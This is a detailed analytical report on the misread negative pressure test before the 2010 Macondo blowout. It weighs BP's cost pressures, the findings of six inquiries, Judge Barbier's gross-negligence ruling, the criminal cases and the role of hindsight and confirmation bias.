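The easiest check was to open the drill pipe again, measure what came out and keep watching. Pressure transmitted by the rubber would have disappeared after a few barrels came out, while a leak would have kept the pipe flowing or brought the pressure back once the crew shut it. The crew had already done most of this by 6 p.m., but they had no expected volume to compare the result with.

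A better check would have been to clear the spacer out of the well, as Guide later agreed the crew should have done, and run the test again. With the spacer gone and the kill line clear, the two gauges would have had to show the same pressure. Pumping the spacer and seawater had taken about an hour the first time, less than the men spent discussing the reading.

They could also have questioned Anderson more closely. He said he had seen the effect many times, so they could have asked him on which wells, how high the pressure went, and above all whether it returned after being bled off. Lambert asked about the effect, but no account describes anyone asking for a particular case.

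### Was it an ad hoc explanation?

An explanation is ad hoc when people adopt it, without independent support, to save a belief from a contrary result. The belief here was that the cement had sealed the well. The chief counsel thought the men started with that assumption and kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves it was true.

The bladder effect does not fit the definition perfectly. Anderson did not present it as a new idea, and Revette backed him up. People on a rig routinely rely on one another's experience, so the word of two experienced men gave Kaluza and Vidrine some independent support for the theory. The theory was also testable. It implied that the pressure would disappear after bleeding, and the pressure did not disappear.

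The bladder effect explanation was probably not invented that evening, but the men used it in an ad hoc way, because they relied on it to set aside a bad result without checking it. The same crew had handled an earlier explanation much better that afternoon. When they suspected that the preventer was leaking, they checked the fluid level in the riser, which was evidence separate from the pressure gauge. Nobody looked for comparable evidence of the bladder effect. The only evidence for it on this well was the reading it was meant to explain, and the only evidence from other wells was two men's recollection.

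### The people ashore

The evidence that nobody asked Houston about the reading is good but incomplete. Pleasant testified that Kaluza telephoned Guide after the first test. Guide denied it, and BP's notes of its interviews with Kaluza do not mention a call. The telephone logs show several calls from Guide to the rig during the test, all shorter than five minutes. Guide said he was asking how the executives' visit was going and never spoke to the well site leaders. Vidrine may have called the engineer Mark Hafle during the test, but apparently not about the results.

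The men on the rig were generally willing to call shore, and had done so the day before about trouble with a valve device in the casing. BP had a written plan for when to call, but it did not mention the negative pressure test, and Hafle later said the plan "was not well written." Morel told BP's investigators that a decision tree called for contacting Guide if the test was unsuccessful. At a hearing in November 2010, Mark Bly, who led BP's internal investigation, could not point to a policy but said BP expected people to call if they did not understand something or needed help.

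That kind of expectation works only for people who know they are confused. Once the men had accepted the bladder effect, they no longer had an unsuccessful test or an unexplained reading to report, which may have been the most damaging result of the explanation.

Guide and three other BP managers and engineers, David Sims, Gregg Walz and Brett Cocales, each told the chief counsel's team that the bladder effect does not exist and that they would have insisted on more testing if someone had called them. The chief counsel called these statements self-serving but believable, because everyone who testified or spoke to the team agreed about the physics. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011), a release from the chief counsel's law firm, Bartlit Beck, stressed that O'Bryan was on the rig during the test and suggested that consulting him or an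 engineer ashore might have prevented the blowout.

Kaluza laid out the theory in his email after the rig had sunk, when the email's readers already knew that the well had leaked. These people might well have rejected the theory if someone had explained it as fully on the evening of the test. But a question that evening might have been vaguer, perhaps only a remark that there had been some odd pressure and that the kill line was now quiet. The onshore team's record also gives some reason for doubt. The team had sent the rig no expected pressures and no pass criterion, meaning a rule set in advance for what counts as a pass. When Hafle spoke to Kaluza about the test that afternoon, he got the impression that Kaluza was not clear about the procedure, yet the call seems to have ended without either man sorting it out. Hafle also spoke to Vidrine about an hour after the test, and work continued.

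A call to shore would therefore have improved the odds, perhaps by a lot, but would not have guaranteed the right answer. Much would have depended on whether the caller mentioned that the pressure had returned after bleeding. The chief counsel recommended that rigs call shore after every negative pressure test, even if the result looks normal, and BP has apparently adopted that rule.

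## What BP's cost, schedule and planning documents show

BP's budgets, emails and staff reviews from the months before the test often mention money, though the published accounts of the discussion on the rig never do. These documents partly support the conclusion that the company's hurry to finish an expensive well explains the misreading. BP's engineers prepared the test late and badly, and the company used an untried fluid in the well to avoid disposal costs. The evidence that haste affected the men reading the gauges is much weaker.

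### The budget and the schedule

In August 2009 BP told its partners, Anadarko and MOEX, that the well would cost about $96.1 million. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) lists three later requests for more money: $27.9 million in January 2010, $27 million in March, and $3.5 million on 14 April to pay for the production casing. The partners agreed each time, which brought the total to $154.5 million. (The bureau was the renamed Minerals Management Service, so this was the regulator's own inquiry.)

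The $58 million overrun given in many accounts is the gap between that total and the first estimate, so it is money the partners had authorised, not what BP had spent. The National Commission's chief counsel put actual spending at more than $142 million, roughly $46 million above the plan.

The well was also at least 38 days late. A hurricane had damaged the first rig in November 2009, and drilling did not resume until February. BP had told the regulator that the Deepwater Horizon would reach its next well, Nile, by 8 March. On that day the rig was still at Macondo, where the crew took at least half an hour to notice a kick. The drill pipe stuck, and they had to cut it and drill around it.

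BP leased the rig for about $533,000 a day, or $22,000 an hour. The bureau's panel estimated the full cost of a day's operations at about $1 million, so the delay alone could account for most of the overspending. Mark Hafle estimated that the well had taken about 70 days for every 10,000 feet drilled, which put it in the slowest tenth of comparable wells. It was also in the worst tenth for total cost and unproductive time.

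### What BP measured and rewarded

BP tracked the cost of Macondo in a list of about 10,000 items, down to a $15 cargo box. The rig had a database of the fastest recorded time for each task, and every day BP told the crew how long the work ahead should take. According to the National Commission's chief counsel, BP told engineers in its guidance to aim for the "technical limit", the time a well would take if everything worked perfectly.

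In 2008, when demand for oil was falling, "every dollar counts" became a priority at BP. The next year John Guide's supervisor noted that Guide had "championed the every dollar counts culture". Early in 2010 David Sims listed finishing wells within their target times as the first priority for himself and Guide. Senior drilling staff could earn bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries above $200,000, and BP based the bonuses partly on performance reviews. The bureau's panel read the 2009 reviews of 13 people who worked on Macondo and found that 12 of the reviews included cost savings as a performance measure.

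The two inquiries disagree about how much the reviews covered safety. The panel wrote that BP had no comparable measure for it. The chief counsel found that safety was first on Guide's list of measures for 2009, and that his supervisor had commented that he needed to "take safety performance to the same level as drilling performance". The chief counsel's account is more specific and probably right. But BP measured safety by recordable injuries, and a low injury count is weak evidence about the chance of a blowout.

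An exchange ten days before the blowout shows the effect. After two minor injuries and two dropped objects in two weeks, Guide suggested halting work for a safety talk, and Sims answered, "Happy to take as much time as you think." So BP's managers were willing to stop a late and expensive rig for the kind of hazard they counted. (The panel found no evidence that the crew held anything longer than its usual daily meeting.)

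The team's risk register, a spreadsheet of things that might go wrong, had the same gap. The chief counsel wrote that it did not include safety at all. The panel wrote instead that the spreadsheet offered a "health and safety" category, but the team put all 23 of its risks under cost, schedule or production. It filed a well control problem, which can kill people, under cost. The register helps show how the team thought, but it is weak evidence about April 2010 because nobody used it for any analysis after June 2009, months before drilling began.

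### Nine decisions that raised the risk

The National Commission's chief counsel compiled the strongest evidence for the cost explanation, a table of nine decisions that made a blowout more likely. He thought a less risky alternative was available in each case.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers (devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole) | Yes | BP, onshore |
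| Not waiting for a stability test of the foamed cement, or not redesigning the mix | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP, onshore |
| Not running the acoustic check of the cement | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Using leftover material as spacer | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Removing the mud from the riser before setting the second cement plug | Unclear | BP, onshore |
| Setting that plug deep in the well, in seawater | Unclear | BP, onshore, with the regulator's approval |
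| Not installing extra barriers | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Not investigating further after the unexplained test readings | Yes | BP, perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Doing other work while replacing the mud in the riser, which made flows harder to measure | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP, on the rig |

Seven of the nine saved time. The bureau's panel made a similar table of seven decisions, some of them also among the nine, and judged that all seven saved time and money. It also found that BP had not put its cost-cutting decisions through its own formal risk assessments. However, the panel found no statement by anyone at BP that they had deliberately traded safety for cost in making a decision.

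The pattern is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Most ways of making a well safer require an extra test, an extra barrier or a wait, so a decision that raises the risk will usually save time, whatever the reason for it. The chief counsel also presented the nine decisions as examples and did not list the times the team spent time to reduce risk. Without those cases, nobody can say how strongly the team's decisions favoured speed.

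Using the eighth row as evidence that time pressure caused the misreading is also circular. The men on the rig stopped investigating because they believed the well had passed the test. Their decision saved time, but that doesn't show that time pressure led them to believe it.

Emails about individual decisions are better evidence, because some give reasons. Guide opposed using more centralizers partly because they might catch on the way down and partly because "it will take ten hrs to install them". Brian Morel told one engineer that BP would use a cement plug instead of a mechanical one because "it doesn't cost us anything to leave it in the hole". But he told other engineers that the mechanical plug was risky to leave in a well for long, so it is hard to tell from his emails which reason decided it.

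The lockdown sleeve is the clearest case. Smaller rigs usually fit these sleeves when they prepare a well for production. In January 2010 Merrick Kelley, who led BP's subsea wells team, calculated that having the Deepwater Horizon do it would save about 5.5 days of rig time and $2.2 million, and Hafle and Sims agreed. The sleeve was the reason for the deep second plug. The bureau's panel thought that without the sleeve, the crew would have set a shallower plug sooner and lowered the pressure in the well by less.

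This decision made a leak more dangerous but did not make the test harder to read. If anything, a larger pressure drop makes a leak easier to see.

Guide was still thinking about cost on the day of the blowout. Ross Skidmore, a BP contractor, had asked for an extra cleaning run to help the sleeve fit properly, and Guide replied, "We will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed."

### Why BP used leftover material as spacer

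After the well lost mud in early April, BP had M-I SWACO mix two batches of crack-plugging material, Form-A-Set and Form-A-Squeeze, in case it happened again. The crew did not need them, and BP was left with hundreds of barrels to get rid of.

Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the US law on hazardous waste, BP would normally have had to ship the material ashore and pay for its treatment and disposal. The law exempts water-based drilling fluids. BP and M-I SWACO reasoned that once the material had been through the well as a spacer, it would count as a drilling fluid and the crew could pour it into the sea. BP therefore told M-I SWACO to combine the two batches and use them as the spacer for the test. The National Commission's chief counsel based this account on BP's internal emails and on testimony, and found no operational reason for the choice. BP's investigators attributed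 it to a "perceived expediency".

Disposal also explains why the crew pumped so much spacer. About 200 barrels are normally enough to keep mud and seawater apart, and the crew pumped more than twice that.

The chief counsel's team could not find anyone in the industry who had used or tested such a mixture as a spacer before. BP did no risk analysis, despite M-I SWACO's warning about blockages. The bureau's panel found no evidence that BP considered whether so much of it might clog the lines to the blowout preventer, or raised the possibility with the crew. An independent expert said a well site leader would normally check the properties of the final blend himself, but Bob Kaluza apparently did not.

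The spacer is the best-documented link between saving money and misreading the test, because it probably helped produce the zero reading on the kill line that reassured everyone. But it made the evidence misleading, and would have done so however patient the men on the rig were. Its use also had little to do with the overrun, since the team would have had the same leftover material and faced the same disposal bill on a well that was on time.

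### How the test procedure took shape

BP had planned Macondo as a producing well from the start, so its engineers could have drafted a temporary abandonment procedure in January with the rest of the drilling plan, but they did not. On 12 April the well site leader Murry Sepulvado wrote from the rig to ask for one, because "we are in the dark". Morel sent a first draft that day, but it left out the negative pressure test, and Ronnie Sepulvado had to ask him to add it.

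Over the next few days Morel moved the second plug from about 6,000 feet to 8,367, scheduled the sleeve for after the plug instead of before it, and decided to set the plug in seawater instead of mud. When he asked his colleagues whether anyone objected to the seawater, Hafle replied, "Seems ok to me." The National Commission's chief counsel counted at least four changes to the procedure in the last nine days and found no formal risk analysis of any of them.

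BP also cut the number of planned negative pressure tests from two to one. The plan that the regulator approved on 16 April called for one test before the crew replaced the mud in the well with seawater and one after. On 18 April Morel asked Guide whether to drop the first, and added, "I have got different opinions from everyone on the team." Guide chose a single test, and Morel replied "Done" twenty minutes later.

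When BP's investigators asked Kaluza about the change, he said the two men were "maybe" trying to save time, but he was guessing and does not seem to have made the decision. Morel's email suggests a technical reason, that the first test would not have lowered the pressure as far as the real operation would. He had earlier put the shortfall at about 360 psi.

By that figure, the first test would still have been worth running. The simulation for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggests that a leak would have shown as about 1,040 psi in the full test, so it should have shown as several hundred psi in the smaller one. The crew would also have seen it before any spacer went into the well, when there was much less to confuse the reading.

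Morel sent the final instructions on the morning of 20 April. Leo Lindner, M-I SWACO's mud engineer, wrote the most detailed procedure for the test while working out how much fluid to pump. It ended, "If you are not sure, stop and ask." But neither document gave the pressures to expect, the volume that should come out when the crew bled the lines, a pass criterion, or a plan for a failed test. Kaluza later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." He left the test out of his briefing to the crew until Jimmy Harrell, the rig's manager, told him to include it.

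Whether a written pass criterion would have prevented the mistake depends on who wrote it. After the blowout, BP's investigators asked Guide and Morel what a successful test looked like, and both said it meant no flow for 30 minutes. The kill line showed no flow for 30 minutes, so if either man had written down that rule, the crew could have cited it as a reason to pass the well. They needed a rule that covered pressure as well as flow, which the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe would have violated.

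### The "seat of our pants" email

On the morning of 17 April, Guide wrote to Sims that there had been so many last-minute changes that the well site leaders were at their wits' end. He quoted their complaint of "flying by the seat of our pants", asked what his authority was, and warned, "The operation is not going to succeed if we continue in this manner."

Sims answered about 90 minutes later, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. He was about to leave for dance practice and suggested talking that afternoon. He wrote that nobody could have planned for the conditions in the well and that "we have to accept some level of last minute changes". He thought that with more time to plan the casing job, the team would have solved the problems before they reached the rig.

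The exchange was not quite an ignored safety warning, though the reply looks terrible now. Sims later said he took the email for passing frustration, and the chief counsel found that Guide's other messages that day supported that reading. Daily Kos, a political blog, quotes Guide writing back that evening, "I totally concur." Guide blamed the chaos on a "huge level of paranoia from engineering leadership", which sounds like a complaint about too much caution rather than about cost-cutting.

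The email is good evidence that the preparation was disorderly and that BP's managers knew it three days before the test. The chief counsel saw no reason why BP could not have paused the work until the planning caught up. A pause would have cost about $1 million a day, and there is no sign that anyone proposed one.

The disorder had sources other than money. In early April BP had reorganised its drilling staff so that engineers and operations managers no longer reported to the same person, which is why Guide was asking about his authority. Nine BP employees responsible for the well had been in their posts for less than six months. Pat O'Bryan worried that "just in time delivery of well plans" was also causing trouble on other rigs. If BP's plans were often late, Macondo's overrun cannot be the main reason they were late there.

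### Did cost pressure cause the misreading?

The National Commission's chief counsel thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns "had an effect, conscious or unconscious, on decision making". The Commission, quoted in ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, said that many of the risky decisions clearly saved time and money, "whether purposeful or not". In November 2010, the Commission's members said they did not believe individual workers had consciously put profit before safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) objected that it was unclear how they had reached this view, given how many of BP's decisions had saved money and added risk.

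One well site leader told investigators that the cost of the well was a concern and that he knew the rig was behind schedule. But he and almost every other witness denied feeling any extra pressure to hurry. They faced lawsuits and possible prosecution, which gave them a reason to deny it. Even if they were all honest, people can be bad at noticing how such pressure affects them. The denials therefore count against a deliberate trade of safety for money, but they are little evidence against an influence the witnesses didn't notice.

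Other reviewers put less weight on the budget. An interim report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described insufficient consideration of risk and a lack of operating discipline. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout Disaster* traced the failures to decades of organisational malfunction and shortsightedness. Neither view rules out cost pressure, since a company focused on cutting costs may well neglect risks that it does not measure. But BP's general drive for efficiency applied to all its wells, while the 38-day delay was specific to Macondo. Separating their effects would require comparing Macondo with how BP prepared tests on wells that were on schedule, and none of these inquiries seems to have done so.

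The case that haste affected the test is strongest for its preparation. John Sprague, BP's engineering manager for the Gulf, testified that more time to write detailed procedures would have improved the chance of a good result. But haste explains only part of what the preparation lacked. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test on any well, and BP's managers said afterwards that the crew knew how to run one without detailed instructions. The missing arithmetic was only a few lines long, and other BP well site leaders did it routinely.

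Impatience is a poor explanation for how the men read the test, because they did not act as if they were in a hurry. About three hours passed between when the crew stopped the pumps and when they declared a pass, which cost about $67,000 at the rig's rental rate. Starting again would probably have taken less than two more hours, a trivial expense on a well that had already cost $142 million.

The bladder effect explanation came from Jason Anderson and Dewey Revette, who worked for Transocean. BP was paying for the delay, and it paid Transocean by the day, so more testing, or even a repair to the cement, would have cost Transocean little and kept the rig earning. The crew did have other reasons to want to finish, but these had more to do with pride than with Macondo's budget. BP compared their times with the best on record, and the industry expert Steve Lewis told the Commission that drillers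 compete to be the fastest.

Fear of an expensive failure may have biased how people read the test, and this subtler pressure is harder to rule out. Repeating the test was cheap, but a failure would have meant repairing the cement, which could take many days at about $1 million a day. People who dread a result may spend a long time on a test and still not read it fairly, because they keep going until they get the result they want. The long discussion and the second test are as consistent with this explanation as with honest care.

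There is no direct evidence for it, however, and the men had reason to expect a pass even without a budget problem. The cement job had apparently gone well, the positive pressure test had held, and the drilling was over. Skidmore testified that at this stage of a well "everybody goes to the mind set that we're through, this job is done", which is presumably also true on wells that are early and under budget.

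## How the inquiries and courts judged the same facts

Between 2010 and 2016, six inquiries examined the negative pressure test, and all concluded that the men on the rig should not have passed it. They differed more over who was to blame and whether money played a part. A federal judge ruled on the same questions after a civil trial in 2013, and prosecutors brought criminal charges against both well site leaders.

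### Six inquiries

BP ordered its own investigation within 24 hours of the explosions and put Mark Bly, its head of safety and operations, in charge. His team could interview BP's employees, including Bob Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, but had restricted access to some other witnesses. The team made no transcripts and did not ask interviewees to check its notes, which later investigators and the court relied on heavily. BP also faced huge claims, which gave it a reason to spread the blame.

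Transocean's June 2011 report was also a company's account of its own conduct. The National Commission's chief counsel had no stake in how the companies were judged, but Congress never gave the Commission the power to compel testimony.

The federal Joint Investigation did have that power. The Coast Guard ran it together with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, which, under its old name, had approved BP's abandonment plan. The National Academy of Engineering studied the blowout at the Interior Department's request and worked largely from evidence others had collected. The Chemical Safety Board took the longest. It could not fine anyone, but Transocean still spent years in court disputing its authority to investigate.

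| Inquiry | Had the test failed? | Who was responsible for reading it? | Did money matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, September 2010 | Failed or inconclusive | Transocean's crew and BP's well site leaders together | Not among its eight key findings |
| Chief counsel, February 2011 | Yes, clearly | BP's well site leaders had the final say; Transocean's crew argued for a pass | Probably, perhaps unconsciously |
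| Transocean, June 2011 | Nobody should have approved the result | BP approved it, though nobody present saw the errors | BP feared losing fluid into the rock, which would cost money and oil |
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, September 2011 | The readings were a serious anomaly that the crew explained away | Both crews misread it; BP was ultimately responsible for operations | Risky decisions saved money, but no proof of a deliberate trade |
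| National Academy of Engineering, 2011 | It did not show that the cement was sound | People on the rig, with no qualified review from shore | Safety did not drive the decisions; motive left open |
| Chemical Safety Board, 2016 | Yes, but less obviously at the time | Both companies, which gave the crew no adequate procedure | One possible influence among several |

The agreement in the second column is strong evidence because BP and Transocean would both have gained from defending the test result, and neither did. Their interests are easier to see in the third column. BP's report found no single action that caused the accident and stressed that several companies were involved, while Transocean's stressed that BP had approved the test.

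The companies' guilty pleas are better evidence on responsibility, since each company was admitting something that hurt it. In November 2012 BP admitted that its well site leaders had "negligently supervised" the test. In January 2013 Transocean admitted that it and BP had seen abnormal pressure on the drill pipe but had taken no further steps to find the source. However, lawyers negotiate the wording of such pleas, and both companies took care to mention the negligence of others.

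### The civil ruling on the test

The blowout led to about 3,000 lawsuits with more than 100,000 named claimants. Most of the federal cases went to Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in New Orleans. He heard the evidence on the causes of the blowout without a jury between February and April 2013 and issued his ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, in 2014.

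Barbier considered the test simple, and all the experts agreed on what counts as a pass. Calvin Barnhill, an expert for Transocean, said that "the tie goes to the failed test", meaning that an unclear result counts as a failure. Barbier found that by about 5:30 p.m. the men should have realized from the readings that the well might be open to the reservoir, or at least that they had to start the test again. In his view, the later reading of 1,400 psi on the drill pipe ruled out a pass, and interpreting the test correctly would have prevented the blowout.

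He accepted that the spacer had probably clogged the kill line. He also found that the men would have read the test correctly if BP had not moved it from the drill pipe to the kill line, and one of BP's own experts agreed. This is plausible, because the quiet kill line reassured everybody, but he may have been too confident. Surviving witnesses said Jason Anderson was already explaining away the drill pipe pressure before the kill line test began.

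Barbier disagreed with the chief counsel about the origin of the bladder effect explanation. He inferred that the idea more likely came from Kaluza than from Anderson, because Kaluza's email after the blowout did not credit Anderson and was more detailed than the explanation Anderson reportedly gave. Lee Lambert also testified that when he asked Kaluza whether the effect was possible, Kaluza said it was.

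The inference seems weak. Kaluza had five days to elaborate on the theory before he wrote the email, and Lambert testified at the same trial that Anderson offered the explanation first. Barbier said he did not need to discuss at length his reasons for doubting the BP witnesses' version, so his full reasoning is unknown. He did not need to settle who proposed the theory, because he held that the well site leaders should have rejected it regardless.

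Barbier also gave little weight to Vidrine's statement that the crew had found his worry about the pressure funny. Lambert and others testified that the crew took the test seriously, and the well data showed them trying to find the cause of some of the odd readings. This evidence does not quite contradict Vidrine, since people can work hard at a problem and still tease a colleague who keeps worrying about it.

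The ruling held both companies responsible for the misreading but blamed BP more, because BP had the final say, could consult engineers ashore, and had chosen the spacer. Vidrine had also heard from one of those engineers, Mark Hafle, while there was still time to act.

### The call between Vidrine and Hafle

At 8:52 p.m., about an hour after the test, Vidrine called Hafle in Houston to discuss how to test the next cement plug. During the ten-minute call, they also discussed the negative pressure test. BP's investigators interviewed Hafle that July, with his own lawyers and one of BP's present, and took notes on what he remembered.

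According to the notes, Vidrine said the kill line had shown zero but there was still pressure on the drill pipe. Hafle replied that this could not happen in a test that was properly lined up, with the right valves open. He suggested that Vidrine consider trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve. Vidrine said he was fully satisfied and had watched the kill line for 30 minutes without seeing a drip. Hafle assumed from this that Vidrine had decided there was no problem.

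Barbier found that they could still have prevented the blowout. Oil and gas did not pass the blowout preventer until about 9:38 p.m., 36 minutes after the call ended. To repeat the test, the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the annular preventer, and those two steps alone would have secured the well. The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 p.m. to check whether they could legally discharge the spacer into the sea, but Vidrine ordered the pumps restarted at 9:14.

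BP argued that Hafle lacked context and wasn't sure which of the two tests Vidrine meant. Barbier answered that Hafle could have asked. He could also have looked at the well's pressures on his office computer, and he had expected a poor cement job.

The judge's version of the call is somewhat stronger than the notes. He wrote in one place that Hafle "expressly told" Vidrine the test could not count as a success, and in another that Hafle had "essentially" told him so. In the notes, Hafle made a remark about how the test was set up but did not pursue it. The notes are unsworn, Hafle had good reason to remember objecting, and neither man testified at the trial. Still, the remark was enough to require another test, because a test with a wrongly set valve cannot show that a well is sound.

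The call is the best evidence of what might have happened if the men had consulted Houston earlier. An engineer who heard both readings saw at once that they were inconsistent, which supports the view that outside advice would have helped. But he gave way when Vidrine, the well site leader, sounded sure. He might have pressed harder if Vidrine had called for advice before anyone declared a pass, rather than to report a result.

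BP's report omits the call and states that the investigators found no evidence that the crew or well site leaders had consulted anyone outside their team about the abnormal pressure. Barbier called this "patently false", because the investigators had the notes. Bly testified that he left the call out because it came after the men had accepted the test. That might have justified a statement limited to the period before they accepted it, but the report's statement has no time limit. Barbier inferred that the team had left the call out to protect BP. Whatever the motive, the omission is a reason to be careful with BP's account of who knew what.

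### Gross negligence and the profit motive

The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, allows a much larger fine for a spill caused by gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The government defined gross negligence as an extreme departure from the care the circumstances require. BP argued for a stricter standard, close to recklessness. Barbier preferred the government's definition but found that BP's conduct met both.

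He started from the principle that greater danger demands greater care. He cited an old example in which leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street for a short time is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of jewels there is gross negligence. A blowout could kill people, and Macondo was a difficult well. BP had already taken risks with the cement and skipped the acoustic check of it, so this test was the only check left. The test was easy to interpret, which made an honest mistake less likely, and repeating it would have cost very little compared with a blowout. He concluded that Vidrine and Hafle had both acted recklessly.

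In law, a person can be reckless without recognizing a danger, if they know facts that would make it obvious to a reasonable person in their position. The finding therefore does not mean that either man knew the well was leaking, and it is compatible with Vidrine sincerely believing that the well had passed the test.

Barbier also held that even if misreading the test was only ordinary negligence, BP had made a series of negligent decisions that together amounted to gross negligence. He called three of them profit-driven: drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipping the acoustic check, and using the leftover material as spacer. He did not describe the misreading as profit-driven.

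Barbier inferred that BP skipped the acoustic check of the cement mainly to save time and money. His evidence was that the technicians and equipment were already on the rig, that BP had several reasons to doubt the cement, and that a BP engineer estimated the check would take 10 to 12 hours and cost about $128,000, plus about $400,000 for the contractor's time. However, BP had followed a decision tree written for this well, and when John Guide asked at that morning's meeting whether they should run the check, nobody said yes. So the evidence of motive is reasonable but indirect.

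Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, and found only BP reckless. He thought BP's conduct bad enough for punitive damages, but the appeals court for his region allows them only when the misconduct comes from company policy or involves a senior policymaker, and he found that neither was true here. This limits the cost explanation, because the judge harshest on BP did not find that its policies had produced the reckless reading of the test. BP asked him to amend the findings or hold a new trial, and he refused in an *Order [As to BP’s Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings, Etc.]* (2014).

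### The criminal cases

In November 2012 a grand jury indicted Kaluza and Vidrine on 23 counts each. For each of the eleven deaths they faced one count of involuntary manslaughter and one of seaman's manslaughter, an old offence that covers fatal negligence on ships. The last count was for negligent pollution under the Clean Water Act.

The trial judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter counts against the well site leaders in 2013, and an appeals court agreed in March 2015. Both courts held that the law applied to people who operate a vessel, not to those who supervise a well. BP had already pleaded guilty to eleven counts under the same law. In December 2015 prosecutors also dropped the involuntary manslaughter counts, saying they could no longer meet the legal standard.

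Vidrine then pleaded guilty to the pollution charge, a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him in April 2016 to ten months' probation and 100 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay $50,000. Kaluza went to trial on the same charge, and a jury acquitted him on 25 February 2016.

The jury's refusal to convict Kaluza even of ordinary negligence is consistent with the civil ruling, because the two cases had different standards of proof. Barbier needed to find only that BP's gross negligence was more likely than not, while the jury had to be sure of Kaluza's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In addition, Barbier's finding of recklessness concerned Vidrine and Hafle. Kaluza had handed over to Vidrine by the end of the test and took no part in the call to Houston.

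A company also answers for what all its employees do. Barbier rejected BP's argument that it should face the larger fine only if it had authorised or approved the misconduct, so he could add together decisions by engineers in Houston and supervisors on the rig, though no single employee had made them all. A jury trying one man can convict him only for his own part. Juries do not give reasons, so the acquittal is not evidence that the jurors thought the test had passed.

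### What the blowout cost BP

The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum fine from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. In January 2015 Barbier put the spill at 3.19 million barrels for calculating the fine, so the finding raised BP's maximum from about $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion. BP settled that July, before he set the fine. Fortune (2015) reported a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion, about $2 billion more than the maximum without the finding.

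The penalty was part of a settlement with the federal government and five states. *BP's $20 billion Deepwater Horizon settlement is a Justice Department record* (Addady, 2015) reported the settlement's final size that October. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, up to $8.8 billion of it was for restoring natural resources, including up to $700 million for damage not yet discovered.

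BP's total cost reached about $65 billion with a further charge in January 2018. BP had raised its own estimate to $61.6 billion before tax in July 2016, a year after Fortune put the total at $53.8 billion.

On 3 December 2026 BP (2026) announced a $6.1 billion trust for its remaining obligations. MarineLink's *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments* (2026) reported that BP had funded it from available cash and could not revoke it. The trust covers what BP already owed under the 2016 settlements, so it does not add to the $65 billion. BP has also offered the five states early payment. Reuters' *BP, Louisiana agree to Deepwater Horizon settlement payout, resolve coastal cases* (2026) reported that Louisiana had accepted a $350 million lump sum in October.

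### Hindsight

Everyone who judged the test in these inquiries and trials knew that the well had blown out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed how it can affect verdicts in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. They told others that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent.

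Judge Barbier excused the crew for missing a pressure change that later turned out to be a sign of the leak. Between 9:01 and 9:08 p.m., the drill pipe pressure rose by 100 psi when it should have been falling, but the rise was slight and the crew were watching figures scroll across a screen. He made no such allowance for the negative pressure test, during which the men had noticed the abnormal pressure and had plenty of time to discuss it.

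Hindsight probably did little to distort the finding that the test had failed. The test required pressure to stay at zero, so a reading of 1,400 psi would have failed it even if the cement had been perfect and the well had never leaked.

A finding of gross negligence is more exposed to the bias, because it depends on how likely a disaster should have seemed at the time. Barbier wrote that a reasonable well site leader would have realised that going ahead would probably cause injuries and deaths. That is a strong claim about a well whose cement job had apparently gone to plan, and it would have been harder to make if the well had held. The claim that BP put profit first is open to the same doubt, because investigators looked for cost-saving decisions on a well they already knew had failed.

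Hafle's reply to Vidrine is the closest thing in the record to an engineer's judgement made before the blowout, although the notes of it date from eleven weeks afterwards. Hafle said he saw that the readings were inconsistent, which suggests that the fault in the test was visible that evening. But he did not stop the work, so the danger may have been less clear to him than it appears in the ruling.

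## What studies of judgement add

The courts decided who was at fault, but not why six men, most with long experience of drilling, reached the same wrong conclusion. The usual psychological explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. Some writers have used the accident records to argue that this bias affected the men, while psychologists have studied it in experiments with people such as doctors and software testers. The records clearly show that the men expected the well to pass. There is less evidence that they interpreted the readings in a biased way, and the experiments help only partly.

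### The Chemical Safety Board's argument

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed eight things the men knew or believed by that evening, and argued that together they made success seem inevitable. Six have already been discussed: the apparently good cement job, the positive pressure test, Donald Vidrine's experience of tests that never failed, the explanation for the riser level, the explanation for the drill pipe pressure, and the lack of flow from the kill line.

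The other two items concern the well's history. Before 20 April Macondo had two kicks and lost mud into the rock on eight dates, and the crews regained control each time. Some readings during the cementing were also odd. A valve device in the casing took much more pressure to activate than expected, and afterwards the mud circulated at a lower pressure than predicted. The crew eventually blamed the low reading on a broken gauge, so people on the rig had already explained away one unexpected pressure reading shortly before the test.

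The list mainly shows that the men had reasons to expect a pass, though the Board thought it "strongly indicates" confirmation bias. Expecting a result is not a bias. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare is right to repeat a positive test before believing it. People are biased when they hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence, or stop looking as soon as they have the answer they want.

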